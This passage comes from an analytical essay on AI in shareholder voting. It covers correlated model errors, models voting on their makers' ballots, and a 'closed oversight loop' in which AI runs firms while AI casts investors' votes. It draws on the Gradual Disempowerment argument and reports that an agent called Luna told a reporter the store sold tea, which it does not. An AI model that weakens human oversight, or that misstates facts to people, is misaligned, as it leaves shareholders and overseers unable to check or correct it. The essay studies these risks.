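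A manager can also test what influenced a model's vote. If it stores the documents, guideline and model version behind each vote, it can reword one paragraph and run the vote again. Suppose the model supports a pay plan when the company calls its targets "rigorous" and opposes the same plan when that word is missing. The manager then knows that the wording decided the vote and can correct the guideline. It can't repeat an analyst's conversation with a chief executive to test its influence in the same way. The test requires the original model version, and a manager that rents its model depends on the supplier to keep that version available.

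The case for AI is weaker when we consider how far one successful attempt at persuasion can spread. An executive who wins over an ISS analyst changes one recommendation at one company, whereas wording that sways a popular model can work for every company that copies it, with every investor that uses the model. Brutian and Beigi count it as a benefit that software applies a policy consistently across thousands of ballots, but software also repeats its misreadings just as consistently.

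### How often models make the same mistakes

When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. In 2021, Kleinberg and Raghavan analyzed firms that rank job applicants and showed that a shared algorithm can leave the firms worse off overall, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own judgment. A firm that ranks applicants independently can still hire a good one whom the others misjudged, but it loses that chance if all the firms make the same errors. Shareholders don't compete for candidates in this way, but they also depend on independence, because the mistakes of thousands of voting investors partly cancel out only if the investors don't all make the same ones.

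Investors could avoid a monoculture by choosing different models, if different models made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two sets of multiple-choice questions and on ratings of how well résumés fitted jobs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked three models to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions that had already been settled.

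| Test | Models | What the researchers measured | Result | Result from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face questions | 349 | How often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong | 42% | 13% |
| Helm questions | 71 | The same | 60% | 33% |
| Résumé ratings | 20 | Correlation between two models' departures from a human rating | About 0.65 | – |
| Forecasts | 3 | Correlation between two models' forecast errors | 0.77 | About 0.75 if half the answers are yes |

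The 60 percent figure on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, is the rate at which two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not a correlation of 0.6. It has no direct equivalent in voting, because if a ballot item has two possible answers, two models that are both wrong must have given the same one. An investor needs to know how often both are wrong on the same item.

Spiro's correlation of 0.77 is probably the weakest evidence in the table, although it looks like the strongest. His measure of error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. When the answer is no, every forecaster's error is positive or zero, and when it is yes, every error is negative or zero. Two people who picked random numbers between 0 and 1 would therefore have errors that correlate at 0.75 if half the answers were yes. The models forecast better than chance, but the correlation alone can't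 be used to tell a shared bias from the difficulty of the questions. Better evidence of a shared bias is that all three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average.

The résumé figure has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because a mistake in the human rating looks like an error that all the models share. Even so, the multiple-choice results leave little doubt that models share errors far more than chance would predict. They also suggest that choosing models from different companies does little to ensure that their errors are independent. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the Helm questions that both got wrong. After Kim and colleagues accounted for accuracy and other features, two models from the same company agreed on their mistakes only 2 to 7 points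 more often than other pairs.

More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies built them. All the models in these studies are now old, so the errors of current models may be even more similar. But current models should also make fewer errors, so the total number of shared errors could still fall.

None of these tests used ballot items, and the results of the voting tests are more mixed. Without a guideline, Llama supported most shareholder proposals and Qwen3 very few, so they can't have shared most of their mistakes. The chatbots in Kekst's test also differed from each other, and sometimes from their own earlier answers. When a chatbot changes its own answers, it lowers the correlation between investors' votes at random, without adding any judgment.

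### What ten voters are worth

A standard formula converts a correlation into a number of independent voters. If *n* voters make equally large errors and every pair's errors correlate at ρ, averaging their judgments reduces error only as much as averaging this many independent judgments would:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The formula holds because averaging *n* independent errors divides their variance (a measure of spread) by *n*. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. Ten voters with a correlation of 0.6 are therefore equivalent to 10 ÷ 6.4, or about 1.6, independent voters.

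| Correlation between errors | Ten voters are worth | A hundred voters are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.77 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

At a correlation of 0.6, another 90 voters add almost nothing. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, at which ten of them would be worth between 2.7 and 5.3 independent forecasters. The 0.6 for voting tools is an assumption. It is close to the résumé figure, but nobody has a reliable figure for ballot items.

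The formula describes averages, but a vote is a choice between two answers, so an example may show the risk better. Suppose ten managers each hold 5 percent of a company's votes, and each gets one ballot item in ten wrong by its own standards. If their mistakes are independent, five or more of them will be wrong on the same item about once in every 600 items. If all ten use the same model with the same guideline and documents, they will all be wrong on the same one item in ten, and half the company's votes will go the wrong way on that item. Each manager makes the same number of mistakes in both cases, so a manager that checks only its own accuracy would see no difference.

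In their hiring simulation, Kim and colleagues found a similar effect among firms that used different models. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose applicants at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly picked language model instead, about 20 percent got none. Some of them were probably unsuitable, so that figure overstates the harm. But if a company's pay plan is easy to misread, the AI systems of many of its large shareholders could make the same mistake.

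### From two proxy advisors to a few model makers

Replacing proxy advisors with in-house AI might not make investors' votes more independent. Suppose five of ten managers follow ISS's house policy and the other five follow Glass Lewis's. If the two firms' errors were unrelated, the ten managers would be equivalent to two independent voters. If the firms' errors correlated at 0.25, they would be equivalent to 1.6. Ten managers who each used a different AI model would also be equivalent to about 1.6 if the models' errors correlated at 0.6.

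Two firms have about 90 percent of the proxy advice market, but most funds receive advice based on custom policies, and the largest managers do their own research. Clients with custom policies still share the advisors' interpretation of company documents, such as whether a director counts as independent or which companies belong in a pay comparison. In-house AI would let each manager choose its own policy, as custom advice already does, but would shift much of the interpretation from two advisors to a few model makers.

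Forecasts of how AI will affect voting differ mostly because some concern voting policies and others concern the underlying models. The article on Mondaq predicts that votes will fragment as more managers bring them in-house, and Paul, Weiss expects even the funds of a single manager to diverge. Both forecasts concern policies. Estin and colleagues focus on models, predicting that large managers' tools will rest on a few major systems and that ordinary chatbots will become a shared substitute for proxy advisors among smaller institutions. *Proxy Advisors* (2025), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, quotes a warning that AI could speed up "unjustified convergence" in recommendations.

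Even without AI, separate teams can make the same voting decisions. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street each had more than one stewardship team in 2026, with independent policies and votes. But Crozier, Wolf and Kovacs (2026), of the proxy solicitor Innisfree, write in *2026 Proxy Season Trends* that in their firm's experience a manager's two teams often still vote the same way, though they may diverge as they write their own policies.

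Concentration among model makers would also be harder to see than concentration among proxy advisors. ISS publishes its house policy, and a company can usually find out what ISS recommended, dispute a wrong figure and campaign against the advice. Teneo's *A Proxy Odyssey* (2026) predicts that most large investors will use AI instead of proxy advisors by 2030, and that companies will then lose this way of gauging investors' views before a meeting. If a model shared by many investors misread a share plan, the company might learn of the error only from the vote result, and would have to raise it with each investor separately.

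An update to a popular model could likewise change many managers' votes at once, even if none of them had changed its guideline. Managers have one advantage over an advisor's clients, which is that they can run a second model on the same item at little cost. If the two models disagree, the manager has good reason to call in an analyst. Even if they agree, both may be wrong, because models often make the same mistakes.

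### Models that vote on their makers' ballots

A proxy advisor can decline to cover its own parent, as ISS promised to do when Deutsche Börse bought it. But a manager whose voting tool runs on Gemini has to vote on directors and pay at Alphabet, which makes Gemini. Managers using Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen have the same problem, since both companies are listed. The problem also arises when the developer isn't listed, because Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and Amazon and Alphabet are major investors in Anthropic. These are a handful of companies among thousands, but the American ones are among the largest holdings of US index funds.

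The nearest evidence comes from research in which one model grades another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, often by more when they came from its own company. Shared errors explain much of this, since a judge that would give the same wrong answer will mark it as correct. This is a reason not to use a model from the same maker to check a voting tool's work. It isn't evidence that a model would support its maker's board, since that would require a bias towards the company and not just towards answers like its own.

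A model could favor its maker without anyone intending it, for example if much of what it learned about the company came from the company's own publicity. A maker could also train its model to be more favorable, though it would lose customers if they found out. The model might instead be harsher on its maker than on other companies.

A manager can check whether a model favors its maker by running the same ballot item twice, once with the maker's name and once with another company's, after removing other details that identify the maker. A researcher could test whether Llama favors Meta by applying Lee and Souther's method of removing organizations' names to Meta's ballot items alone.

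The effect of a biased voting tool depends on who controls a company's votes. Founders control most of the votes at Alphabet and Meta through shares with extra voting rights, so a biased tool could change how many votes go against the board but would rarely change the result. Microsoft and Amazon have one vote per share, so a bias shared by many large investors could decide a close vote. A manager that finds a bias, or can't rule one out, could have its analysts decide how to vote at these few companies, which would add little work.

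## Whether AI systems could end up overseeing AI-run firms

A voting tool that runs on Gemini and votes on the directors of Alphabet, Gemini's developer, is an exception among thousands of companies. Such overlap between the voting system and the company would become normal if many companies were managed by AI and their investors also used AI to vote. The result could be a closed oversight loop, in which AI systems make a firm's decisions and also cast the votes meant to check them, without effective human judgement at either stage.

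### The argument in five steps

The argument that this could happen runs as follows:

1. AI systems make a company's main business decisions, or shape them so heavily that executives only approve.
2. AI systems draft the proxy statement and the other filings in which the company explains those decisions.
3. AI systems at the company's large shareholders read the filings and propose votes.
4. People at those shareholders approve the proposed votes without really reviewing them.
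5. The vote therefore no longer carries human judgement about how the company is run.

Once investors approve an AI system's proposed votes without reading them, no human judgement goes into the vote, even if people still run the company. This matters more if AI systems run the company too. When executives choose a bad merger and defend it in a misleading filing, at least a few people know the facts, and any of them could object, resign or talk to a reporter. If AI systems chose the merger and wrote the filing, perhaps nobody at the company would know what was wrong with it. If the investor's model tends to make the same mistakes as the company's model, it may accept the faulty reasoning too.

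The five steps concern only the vote. To conclude that nobody oversees the company, one would also have to show that courts, lenders and everyone else who can restrain managers had stopped restraining them.

### Why fund managers monitor companies so little

The worry has roots in agency theory, which studies what happens when one person (the agent) manages something for another (the principal). In 1976 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling applied it to companies. Someone who owns a whole company and spends a dollar of its money on a nicer office loses a dollar. If that person sells 95 percent of the shares but keeps the job, each wasted dollar costs them only five cents, so they will probably waste more. The outside owners can pay to monitor the manager, and the manager can pay to show good faith, for example by funding an audit. Jensen and Meckling counted both expenses, plus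 any remaining loss, as agency costs.

Voting is one way to monitor a company, but much of it is done by fund managers, who are agents too because they invest their clients' money. Gilson and Gordon (2013) argue in *The Agency Costs of Agency Capitalism* that this second layer of agents brings its own costs.

Bebchuk and Hirst (2019), in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance*, explain why managers of index funds, which hold shares in every company in an index, should have little incentive to vote well. Suppose a fund charges 0.05 percent a year and holds $1 billion of a company's shares. If better voting raised the company's value by 1 percent, the fund's investors would gain $10 million and the manager would collect about $5,000 a year in extra fees. Rival funds that track the same index would gain just as much without doing the work, so the manager couldn't use the result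 to attract clients.

The example's numbers are invented, but real spending was of the same order. According to Harvard Magazine's *Index funds defer to corporate management*, Bebchuk and Hirst estimated that BlackRock spent less than $5,000 and fewer than four days of staff time a year on stewardship for each $1 billion holding. Vanguard and State Street spent less than half as much money and fewer than two days.

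Index fund managers also have reasons to side with a company's executives. Bebchuk and Hirst list the business that companies bring them, the extra disclosure duties they can face if they confront a company in which they own more than 5 percent, and the risk that angry executives would seek tougher regulation. The three largest index fund managers together voted about a quarter of the shares in S&P 500 companies, and Bebchuk and Hirst calculated that this could reach 40 percent within two decades.

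Bebchuk and Hirst name two groups of scholars who dispute their analysis and think better of index funds: Fisch, Hamdani and Solomon, and Kahan and Rock. Bebchuk and Hirst also concede that managers do more than the fees alone would justify, because they feel a sense of duty and want to look responsible. BlackRock's index stewardship team has grown from 16 people in 2009 to more than 60, according to BlackRock (2026). A manager trying to spend as little as possible would probably not have expanded its team this way.

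Agency theory supports two opposing predictions about AI voting. AI lowers the cost of monitoring, and people usually buy more of something when it gets cheaper, so asset managers may monitor more. But a manager that earns almost nothing from a better vote has a strong incentive to spend less on voting rather than improve its votes. Much of the disagreement about the closed loop, in which AI systems oversee AI-run firms, is about which of these managers will do.

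### *Gradual Disempowerment*

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about society as a whole. It argues that people could slowly lose influence as machines replace them in the economy, culture and government, even if no AI system planned it. The paper focuses more on this gradual loss than on an AI system seizing power.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that institutions such as the economy and the state serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them explicitly by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human work and thought, which forces them to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues call this implicit alignment, and they think we underrate it because we have never seen an economy or a state without it. For example, a government funded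 by income taxes needs productive citizens, but it would need them much less if it were funded by taxes on AI companies' profits.

The argument also covers how the loss could grow. Where institutions already reward something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did. Harm can also spread between institutions, for example when companies use their wealth to influence regulation. People might eventually be unable to command resources or affect what happens to them, and Kulveit and colleagues consider human extinction a plausible result.

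This argument can be extended slightly to cover shareholder votes. The vote is an explicit control on a company, and an investor weakens it by automating its votes. There is also an implicit control, because the company needs accountants, engineers and managers who might refuse to do something, and the fund manager needs analysts who might ask about it. A company weakens this implicit control when it replaces its staff with AI.

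Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose to competitors that don't, partly because AI will work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow. That could well be true in management, where a system might change prices every minute, but shareholders usually have weeks to consider a ballot, so speed is no reason to leave people out of voting. The pressure to automate voting comes from cost, because index funds compete on fees.

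Kulveit and colleagues also warn that prosperity could hide the change, because people might grow richer while losing influence. A company in a closed loop could produce good returns for years, and its owners would then be unable to tell from the share price that they had lost the ability to object.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes two scenarios of this kind, including the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and argues that such scenarios assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose influence. The history of corporate governance gives some reason to doubt that the change would be so smooth. After the accounting fraud at Enron, Congress rewrote the rules on audits and financial reports within a year. A scandal at an AI-run company whose investors' AI tools had approved everything would probably provoke a similar reaction.

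Such a reaction works only if people can still take over. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that delegation may reduce human influence if dependence grows and people lose practical ways to contest or replace the systems. A fund manager can still take over if it has enough skilled staff to vote without its tool and can find another supplier. It might later lose that ability because, according to Kulveit and colleagues, firms that expect AI to take over a task stop training people to do it, even before the AI is ready. JPMorgan has so far hired more stewardship staff instead.

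### How much management AI does in 2026

The most direct tests of AI management come from Andon Labs, a company that sets up small businesses for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) to run. According to *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the project began with a vending machine at the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which develops Claude. An agent was meant to run the business with no human input. Within a year, the project had grown to include stores and cafés.

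The agents have made basic mistakes. In a vending trial in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, people quickly manipulated the agent, and the business lost more than $1,000. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Anthropic concluded the agents still needed substantial human support, even with better tools.

Andon Market, a store in San Francisco, uses an agent called Luna that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson said that the earlier vending agents kept buying stock without noticing how close they were to bankruptcy, and that Luna understands its cash position better. But Luna told a reporter that the store sold tea, which it doesn't. The store had taken in only $2,000 in revenue when *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store* described it. Backlund, another member of the Andon team, said the agent could do each of a shopkeeper's tasks separately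 but might lack "a strategic element".

Andon also opened a café in Stockholm. Its agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, according to Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. When the staff objected, the agent suggested using the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

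The baristas are a small example of what Kulveit and colleagues mean by implicit alignment. The café couldn't serve food without them, so they saw the agent's mistake and could stop it, even though nobody had appointed them to supervise the agent. In a business with no human staff, customers would have been the first people to see the mistake.

Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) describes the store as a controlled experiment, and none of these trials shows that AI runs an established company or that it couldn't. The agents got better at handling cash within about a year, and Luna's model is already old. Heavy use of AI would also look different at a listed company, where an executive could adopt a model's forecast and budget unchanged and still be the one who signs the budget. Outsiders couldn't distinguish this from a decision the executive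 had thought through.

### What the human-director rule guarantees

The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs most large US companies, still requires a board of directors to manage the company or direct its management, and each director must be "a natural person". California and Nevada have the same rule, according to *Why Your Next Director Might Not Be An LLC*. So neither an AI system nor a company controlled by one can sit on a board in these states.

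The rule guarantees that a person is answerable for the firm's decisions, but not that a person makes them. A board can delegate nearly all daily management. It can also act without meeting if every director consents electronically, so five directors could in principle approve an AI-written strategy from their phones. A court might still find that they had ignored their duty of care to the company.

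Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on reports from its officers and employees. They may also rely on outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care, but the statute calls such an expert a "person". On a plain reading, a director who relied on a chatbot's advice would have a weaker defense than one who relied on a finance chief's report that the same chatbot had written. This could encourage boards to put an officer's name on AI work, which helps only if the officer checks it.

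Boards may also get better at questioning AI. Vanguard's *2025 Investment Stewardship Annual Report* notes that many companies used their yearly board evaluations to find missing skills, including AI expertise, and recruited directors who had them.

The next two steps of the argument, the use of AI in company reporting and in shareholder voting, are further along than AI management. Researchers have found AI-written language in companies' earnings calls, and filing software increasingly includes AI. But a company's chief executive and finance chief must personally certify its annual and quarterly reports, even if AI drafts them. JPMorgan's tool reportedly recommends votes to the asset manager, while most other large managers haven't disclosed whether their tools do.

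### What people could review in five minutes an item

Whether people really review the votes depends partly on time. Take an investor that votes at 3,000 meetings a year, roughly JPMorgan's US workload, with nine items at each. If a person spends five minutes on every item, the work takes

3,000 × 9 × 5 minutes = 135,000 minutes, or 2,250 hours.

That is little more than one employee's working year. The table divides such totals by the size of actual teams and adds estimates for a more careful review of 30 minutes per item. The BlackRock row covers its index team's votes worldwide in 2025. The last row divides JPMorgan's US workload among a team of four.

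| Investor | Items a year | Stewardship staff | Hours per person at 5 minutes an item | Hours per person at 30 minutes an item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, US meetings | 27,000 | 31 | 73 | 435 |
| BlackRock, index portfolios | 154,644 | 60 | 215 | 1,289 |
| Four-person team, same US meetings | 27,000 | 4 | 563 | 3,375 |

JPMorgan's team could spend five minutes on every US item in less than two working weeks per person, although it also covers the rest of the world and talks to companies. BlackRock's team would need about five weeks per person. Lack of time therefore doesn't justify a large manager leaving routine votes entirely to software. Spending thirty minutes on each item would be difficult for JPMorgan and would take up most of the year at BlackRock, whose index team also held 2,373 meetings with companies in 2025.

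Most stewardship teams are small, which makes the task much harder. Glass Lewis (2026) surveyed asset managers and pension funds in late 2025 and found that 69 percent had fewer than five stewardship staff and only 7 percent had more than 20. If a team of four spent five minutes on each of 27,000 items, all four would need to work full-time for 14 weeks.

Seasonal voting makes this worse. If two-thirds of the items fell within a ten-week season, reviewing them would take 1,500 of the 1,600 hours that four people work in that time, leaving only 100 for the difficult votes. Many small teams hold fewer companies than this, and portfolio managers can help. But 67 percent of the investors in Glass Lewis's survey considered their stewardship resources adequate and had no plans to add to them. Glass Lewis, which sells stewardship services, calls the survey indicative and not representative of the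 whole market.

Five minutes is plenty of time to review an uncontested director with no warning signs. For a pay plan, it is enough to read the software's summary and see whether the reasoning makes sense, but not to check the summary against a long proxy statement. If the software has overlooked a clause that pays out share awards regardless of performance, its summary will read just as clearly, and a reviewer who reads nothing else will approve the plan.

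BlackRock's report describes how a large manager divides the work today. An outside vendor applies BlackRock's guidelines to recommend votes on routine items that seem uncontentious. BlackRock's staff regularly review these recommendations and can override them until the deadline. Other items go to an analyst, who can refer high-profile ones, such as mergers and activist campaigns, to senior staff or a committee.

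This is close to default voting for routine items, and the report does not attribute it to AI. BlackRock also hires outside specialists to check a sample of its votes against its guidelines. This check can catch votes that break the guidelines, but it can't show whether following them was sensible at a particular company. BlackRock doesn't report how many items its staff opened or how many recommendations they changed.

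### What AI would replace

The simplest objection to the closed-loop argument is that much voting was already mechanical. Some mutual funds followed ISS almost entirely, and others had software apply a custom policy. If nobody at a fund was reading the ballots in 2015, replacing ISS with AI doesn't reduce human review at that fund.

When a fund followed the proxy advisor ISS without doing its own review, it usually relied on the judgement, perhaps biased, of an analyst who had read the company's filing. If a language model now does the reading, either at the fund or at the proxy advisor, there may be no person left who looks at the company's case, even if the way the fund casts its votes hasn't changed.

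Human voters also rarely opposed management. BlackRock's index team supported management on about 88 percent of proposals in 2025. *Divergent Mandates* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that Capital Group, JPMorgan, Vanguard and Geode Capital each opposed fewer than 5 percent of directors in 2025, before JPMorgan adopted Proxy IQ. Dimensional opposed 12.4 percent and State Street 10.7 percent. *US proxy voting trends* compared the top 10 US fund managers with 40 others and found that the largest managers supported management more often than smaller ones.

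These figures suggest that there was less oversight to lose than the closed-loop argument implies. But opposition can also be rare because the vote works. A board that expects a large investor to oppose a pay plan may change the plan before the ballot, and the investor then votes in favor. Oversight therefore depends on whether boards expect investors to notice a bad plan, which can't be determined from voting records.

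AI might not go easier on management. The chatbots in Kekst's test backed companies less often than ISS did, and the model trained on share-price reactions opposed most contested management items. AI systems overseeing AI-run firms could therefore be harsh, voting out competent directors for reasons that no person at the investor had considered. Executives would then be the first to object to the lack of human judgement.

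AI could even increase scrutiny. Suppose a voting tool picks out the hardest 5 percent of the 27,000 items in the example above. Spending an hour on each of these 1,350 items would take 1,350 hours, 900 fewer than spending five minutes on every item, and a four-person team could manage that. But the analysts would miss any hard item that the tool wrongly classified as routine. They could use the 900 hours saved to check a random sample of the remaining items and estimate how often this happens.

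Agency theory leaves open whether managers would use the time this way. JPMorgan enlarged its team, but a small firm under pressure to cut fees could install the same kind of tool and lay off its only analyst.

Defenders of automated voting can also point out that people keep real control by writing the guidelines. Software that applies a firm's rule on directors' attendance carries out a human decision. But people write guidelines before the voting season, for the kinds of cases they already know. A guideline on auditors would probably not cover a company that had replaced most of its finance department with AI agents. The voting tool would have to judge whether that made the accounts less reliable, unless it recognized that the guideline didn't cover the case. People can also override the tool, as Daly hoped when he said that AI should enhance human judgement, but only on the ballot items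 they review.

### Checks that don't depend on fund managers' votes

Shareholder votes are only one restraint on managers. Lenders can refuse to renew a loan or demand a higher interest rate, and unlike a shareholder, a lender doesn't need a majority to agree. Regulators can punish misleading filings and unsafe products, and customers can leave. An AI-run company would face all of these restraints, even if fund managers stopped reading proxy statements.

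Investors can also sell their shares, which lowers the price and makes it more expensive for the company to pay staff or buy other firms with stock. But Bebchuk and Hirst note that an index fund can't sell as long as the company stays in the index. Its main ways to object are therefore voting and talking to the board. About 90 percent of the public shares that BlackRock manages for clients are in index portfolios.

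Activist investors look like an independent check because they do their own research and risk their own money. CAIA, an association of investment professionals, explains in a summary of Gilson and Gordon's work that large institutions are reticent, not apathetic. These institutions seldom start a campaign, but activists can bring them questions the institutions care about.

This arrangement still depends on large investors' votes. Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, observes that executives usually settle with activists in private, largely because a contest would put the chief executive's job at risk. If institutions' AI tools voted predictably for management, activists would have little leverage. If a flood of press releases could sway the tools, an activist with a poor case might win a settlement.

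Courts are more independent because judges will hear a case however the investors voted, with an important exception. Under Delaware law, a deal in which a director or controlling shareholder has a personal interest can be safe from lawsuits over that conflict if shareholders without such an interest approve it in an informed, uncoerced vote. If the controlling shareholder is buying out everyone else, independent directors must also recommend the deal, unless the company can show that it was fair.

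Outside shareholders' votes can matter even at controlled companies. Founders control board elections at companies such as Alphabet and Meta, but a founder who wants to sell a private business to a company he controls may seek the other shareholders' approval to keep the deal out of court. If AI tools cast most of those votes and no one reviews them, the deal could go through with little review by human shareholders and none by a judge. A plaintiff might argue that such a vote wasn't informed. The statute doesn't mention AI, so a court would have to decide whether a shareholder is informed when a model has read the proxy statement on the shareholder's behalf.

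### What would close the loop

The loop would close fully only if several things were true together. The table compares them with the position in October 2026.

| Condition | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI makes most major decisions at listed companies | Not shown; the public trials involve vending machines, a store and a café |
| Boards approve AI proposals without forming their own view | Directors must be human; how closely they check AI work is unknown |
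| AI drafts filings that nobody at the company verifies | Companies use AI for drafting, but executives still have to certify financial reports |
| AI proposes votes at investors with enough shares to decide the result | Reported at JPMorgan; undisclosed at most of the largest managers |
| Staff approve nearly all of those votes unread | Unknown; the managers discussed here don't publish the figures |
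| Guidelines leave hard cases to the model | Not at JPMorgan, whose rules send them to people; undisclosed at most others |
| Courts, lenders, regulators and activists no longer restrain managers | No |
| Investors can't return to voting without AI | No; large managers still have skilled staff, and proxy advisors still employ analysts |

No company described here meets all of these conditions, and the evidence that AI runs listed companies is the weakest part of the case. Approval without review, by contrast, requires no advance in AI. Some funds came close to it long before language models, and an outsider couldn't tell if it had become common.

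AI systems could also end up overseeing AI-run firms on some ballot items before others. Activists, reporters and senior staff at every large investor follow a contested merger, but almost nobody follows the yearly vote to confirm a company's auditor. If a company used AI to prepare its accounts, the auditor used AI to test them and investors used AI to approve the auditor, a person would sign at each stage, but perhaps none of the signers would have examined the figures. Each firm could adopt AI to cut its own costs, without knowing how much the others relied on it.

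## Ways to keep owners' judgement in the vote

The savers whose money buys the shares have a strong claim to decide how automated votes should go, but very few of them will read a ballot. Pass-through voting, AI representatives and investor assemblies are meant to get savers' views into the vote without requiring them to read ballots. Other controls are intended to make the asset manager's staff really review what its software proposes.

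### How a saver's choice becomes a vote

Vanguard runs the largest pass-through program for individual investors, called Investor Choice. An investor picks one of five voting policies, and Vanguard applies it to all the investor's participating funds until the investor changes it. If a fund owns a million shares of a company and investors with 2 percent of the fund have picked the same policy, the fund votes 20,000 shares under that policy. If an investor never picks a policy, the fund's own policy applies.

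Vanguard (2026) announced in September that participation had grown more than sixfold in a year, to 507,000 investors. But Vanguard had also opened the program to many more people. The table combines figures from that announcement, Vanguard (2025) and Vanguard's *Investor Choice* web page. The percentages are approximate because Vanguard rounds the number of eligible investors.

| Year | Eligible investors | Participants | Take-up by number | Take-up by assets |
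|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 400,000 | 6,800 | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| 2024 | 2 million | 40,000 | 2.0% | About 2% |
| 2025 | 4 million | 82,000 | 2.1% | 3.4% |
| 2026 | Nearly 22 million | 507,000 | 2.3% | 3.8% |

The take-up rate has hardly moved since the early pilot. Participants held $151 billion of the roughly $4 trillion in eligible assets, but for 28 percent of that money they chose the fund's own policy, which would have applied anyway. Investors have therefore chosen a different policy for only about 2.7 percent of eligible assets.

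Savers don't always choose the voting policy themselves. Nearly 80 retirement plan sponsors, mostly employers, have picked one for plans with more than a million members. The average participant's holding also rose from about $110,000 to almost $300,000 in a year, which suggests that large accounts brought in much of the new money.

In a Vanguard survey, 57 percent of investors said they wanted to take part in such programs. Hart, Landemore and Zingales (2026), in *How to Implement Shareholder Democracy*, attribute the low take-up to rational apathy. They reason that an index fund investor owns pieces of perhaps 500 companies and has almost no chance of deciding any vote, so learning about the issues isn't worth the time. Take-up has been higher among institutions. By the end of 2023, clients with almost $600 billion of the $2.6 trillion eligible had enrolled in BlackRock's program, which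 then served institutional investors.

Convenience also affects take-up. Among people who held the funds directly at Vanguard in 2025, take-up was 9 percent by assets, although they may be more interested in voting than other investors. Vanguard has since let customers of other brokers enroll through the voting website ProxyVote.com and added a sign-up link through Amazon's Alexa. It plans to include all its US equity index funds by the end of 2027, which would bring eligible assets to $6.4 trillion, according to Vanguard (2026).

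### Who writes the policies, and how they vote

The table shows who decides the vote under each policy and how much of the participating money followed it in 2026. The last four columns give the percentage of ballot items that each policy supported in Vanguard's Russell 1000 fund between April and June 2025.

| Policy | Who decides the vote | Share of participating assets | Directors | Pay plans | Auditors | Shareholder proposals |
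|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company Board-Aligned | The company's own board | 38% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Fund Proxy Policy | The fund's trustees set it and stewardship staff apply it | 28% | 99 | 98 | 100 | 8 |
| Egan-Jones Wealth-Focused | Egan-Jones, a smaller proxy advisor | 22% | 98 | 68 | 99 | 37 |
| Glass Lewis ESG | Glass Lewis | 12% | 76 | 56 | 44 | 63 |
| Mirror Voting | Other shareholders, whose votes it copies | 1% | – | – | – | – |

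Weighted by participants' 2026 choices, the policies would have supported about 87 percent of pay plans in this fund, compared with 98 percent under Vanguard's own policy. But participants hold so little of the total that the effect across all eligible assets would be less than half a percentage point.

The percentage choosing the Glass Lewis ESG policy fell from 45 in 2023 to 12 in 2026. This doesn't show that investors changed their minds, because the available funds and policies changed too. The pilot began with three funds, including an ESG fund whose participants still overwhelmingly chose that policy in 2025, and Vanguard added the Egan-Jones policy only in 2025. The percentages are also weighted by assets, so they mostly reflect the views of richer investors. Among Vanguard's direct clients in 2025, those with less than $100,000 chose the ESG policy for 40 percent of their participating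 money, compared with 13 percent for those with more than $5 million.

Investors who choose the most popular policy give up oversight, because their shares are always voted as the company's board recommends. If AI systems ran the company and drafted the board's recommendations, these investors' votes would automatically follow them. Mirror voting has a similar weakness because it copies other investors' votes, whether those were decided by analysts or AI tools. The other three policies leave room for judgement, which Vanguard says belongs to whoever applies them. An investor who picks one of these chooses a general approach but has no say in whether a person or a language model reads the filing.

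Hart and colleagues object that managers still control which voting options savers get, and that if all savers did choose, power would return to the proxy advisors who write those options. Altiorem's research summary *Fragmentation of shareholder power* lists another possible drawback, which is that pass-through voting could weaken investors as a group. A board has more reason to listen to one manager with 8 percent of the votes than it would if that 8 percent were split five ways.

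### An AI representative for each investor

A menu of five policies can't express the views of an investor who supports climate proposals except in the industry she works in. Fulay and colleagues give this example to argue for AI representatives, language models that learn each investor's preferences and vote accordingly. The investor would answer questions, some of them open-ended, about her background and views, and update her answers over time. A model would then read each proposal and estimate how likely she would be to support it.

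The fund combines these estimates, giving more weight to larger holdings. If investor *i* has *s*ᵢ in the fund, her weight is

*v*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ ÷ (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ)

and if πᵢ is the probability that she would support the proposal, the fund's estimated support is

*v*₁π₁ + *v*₂π₂ + … + *v*ₙπₙ

Here is the calculation for an invented fund with three investors.

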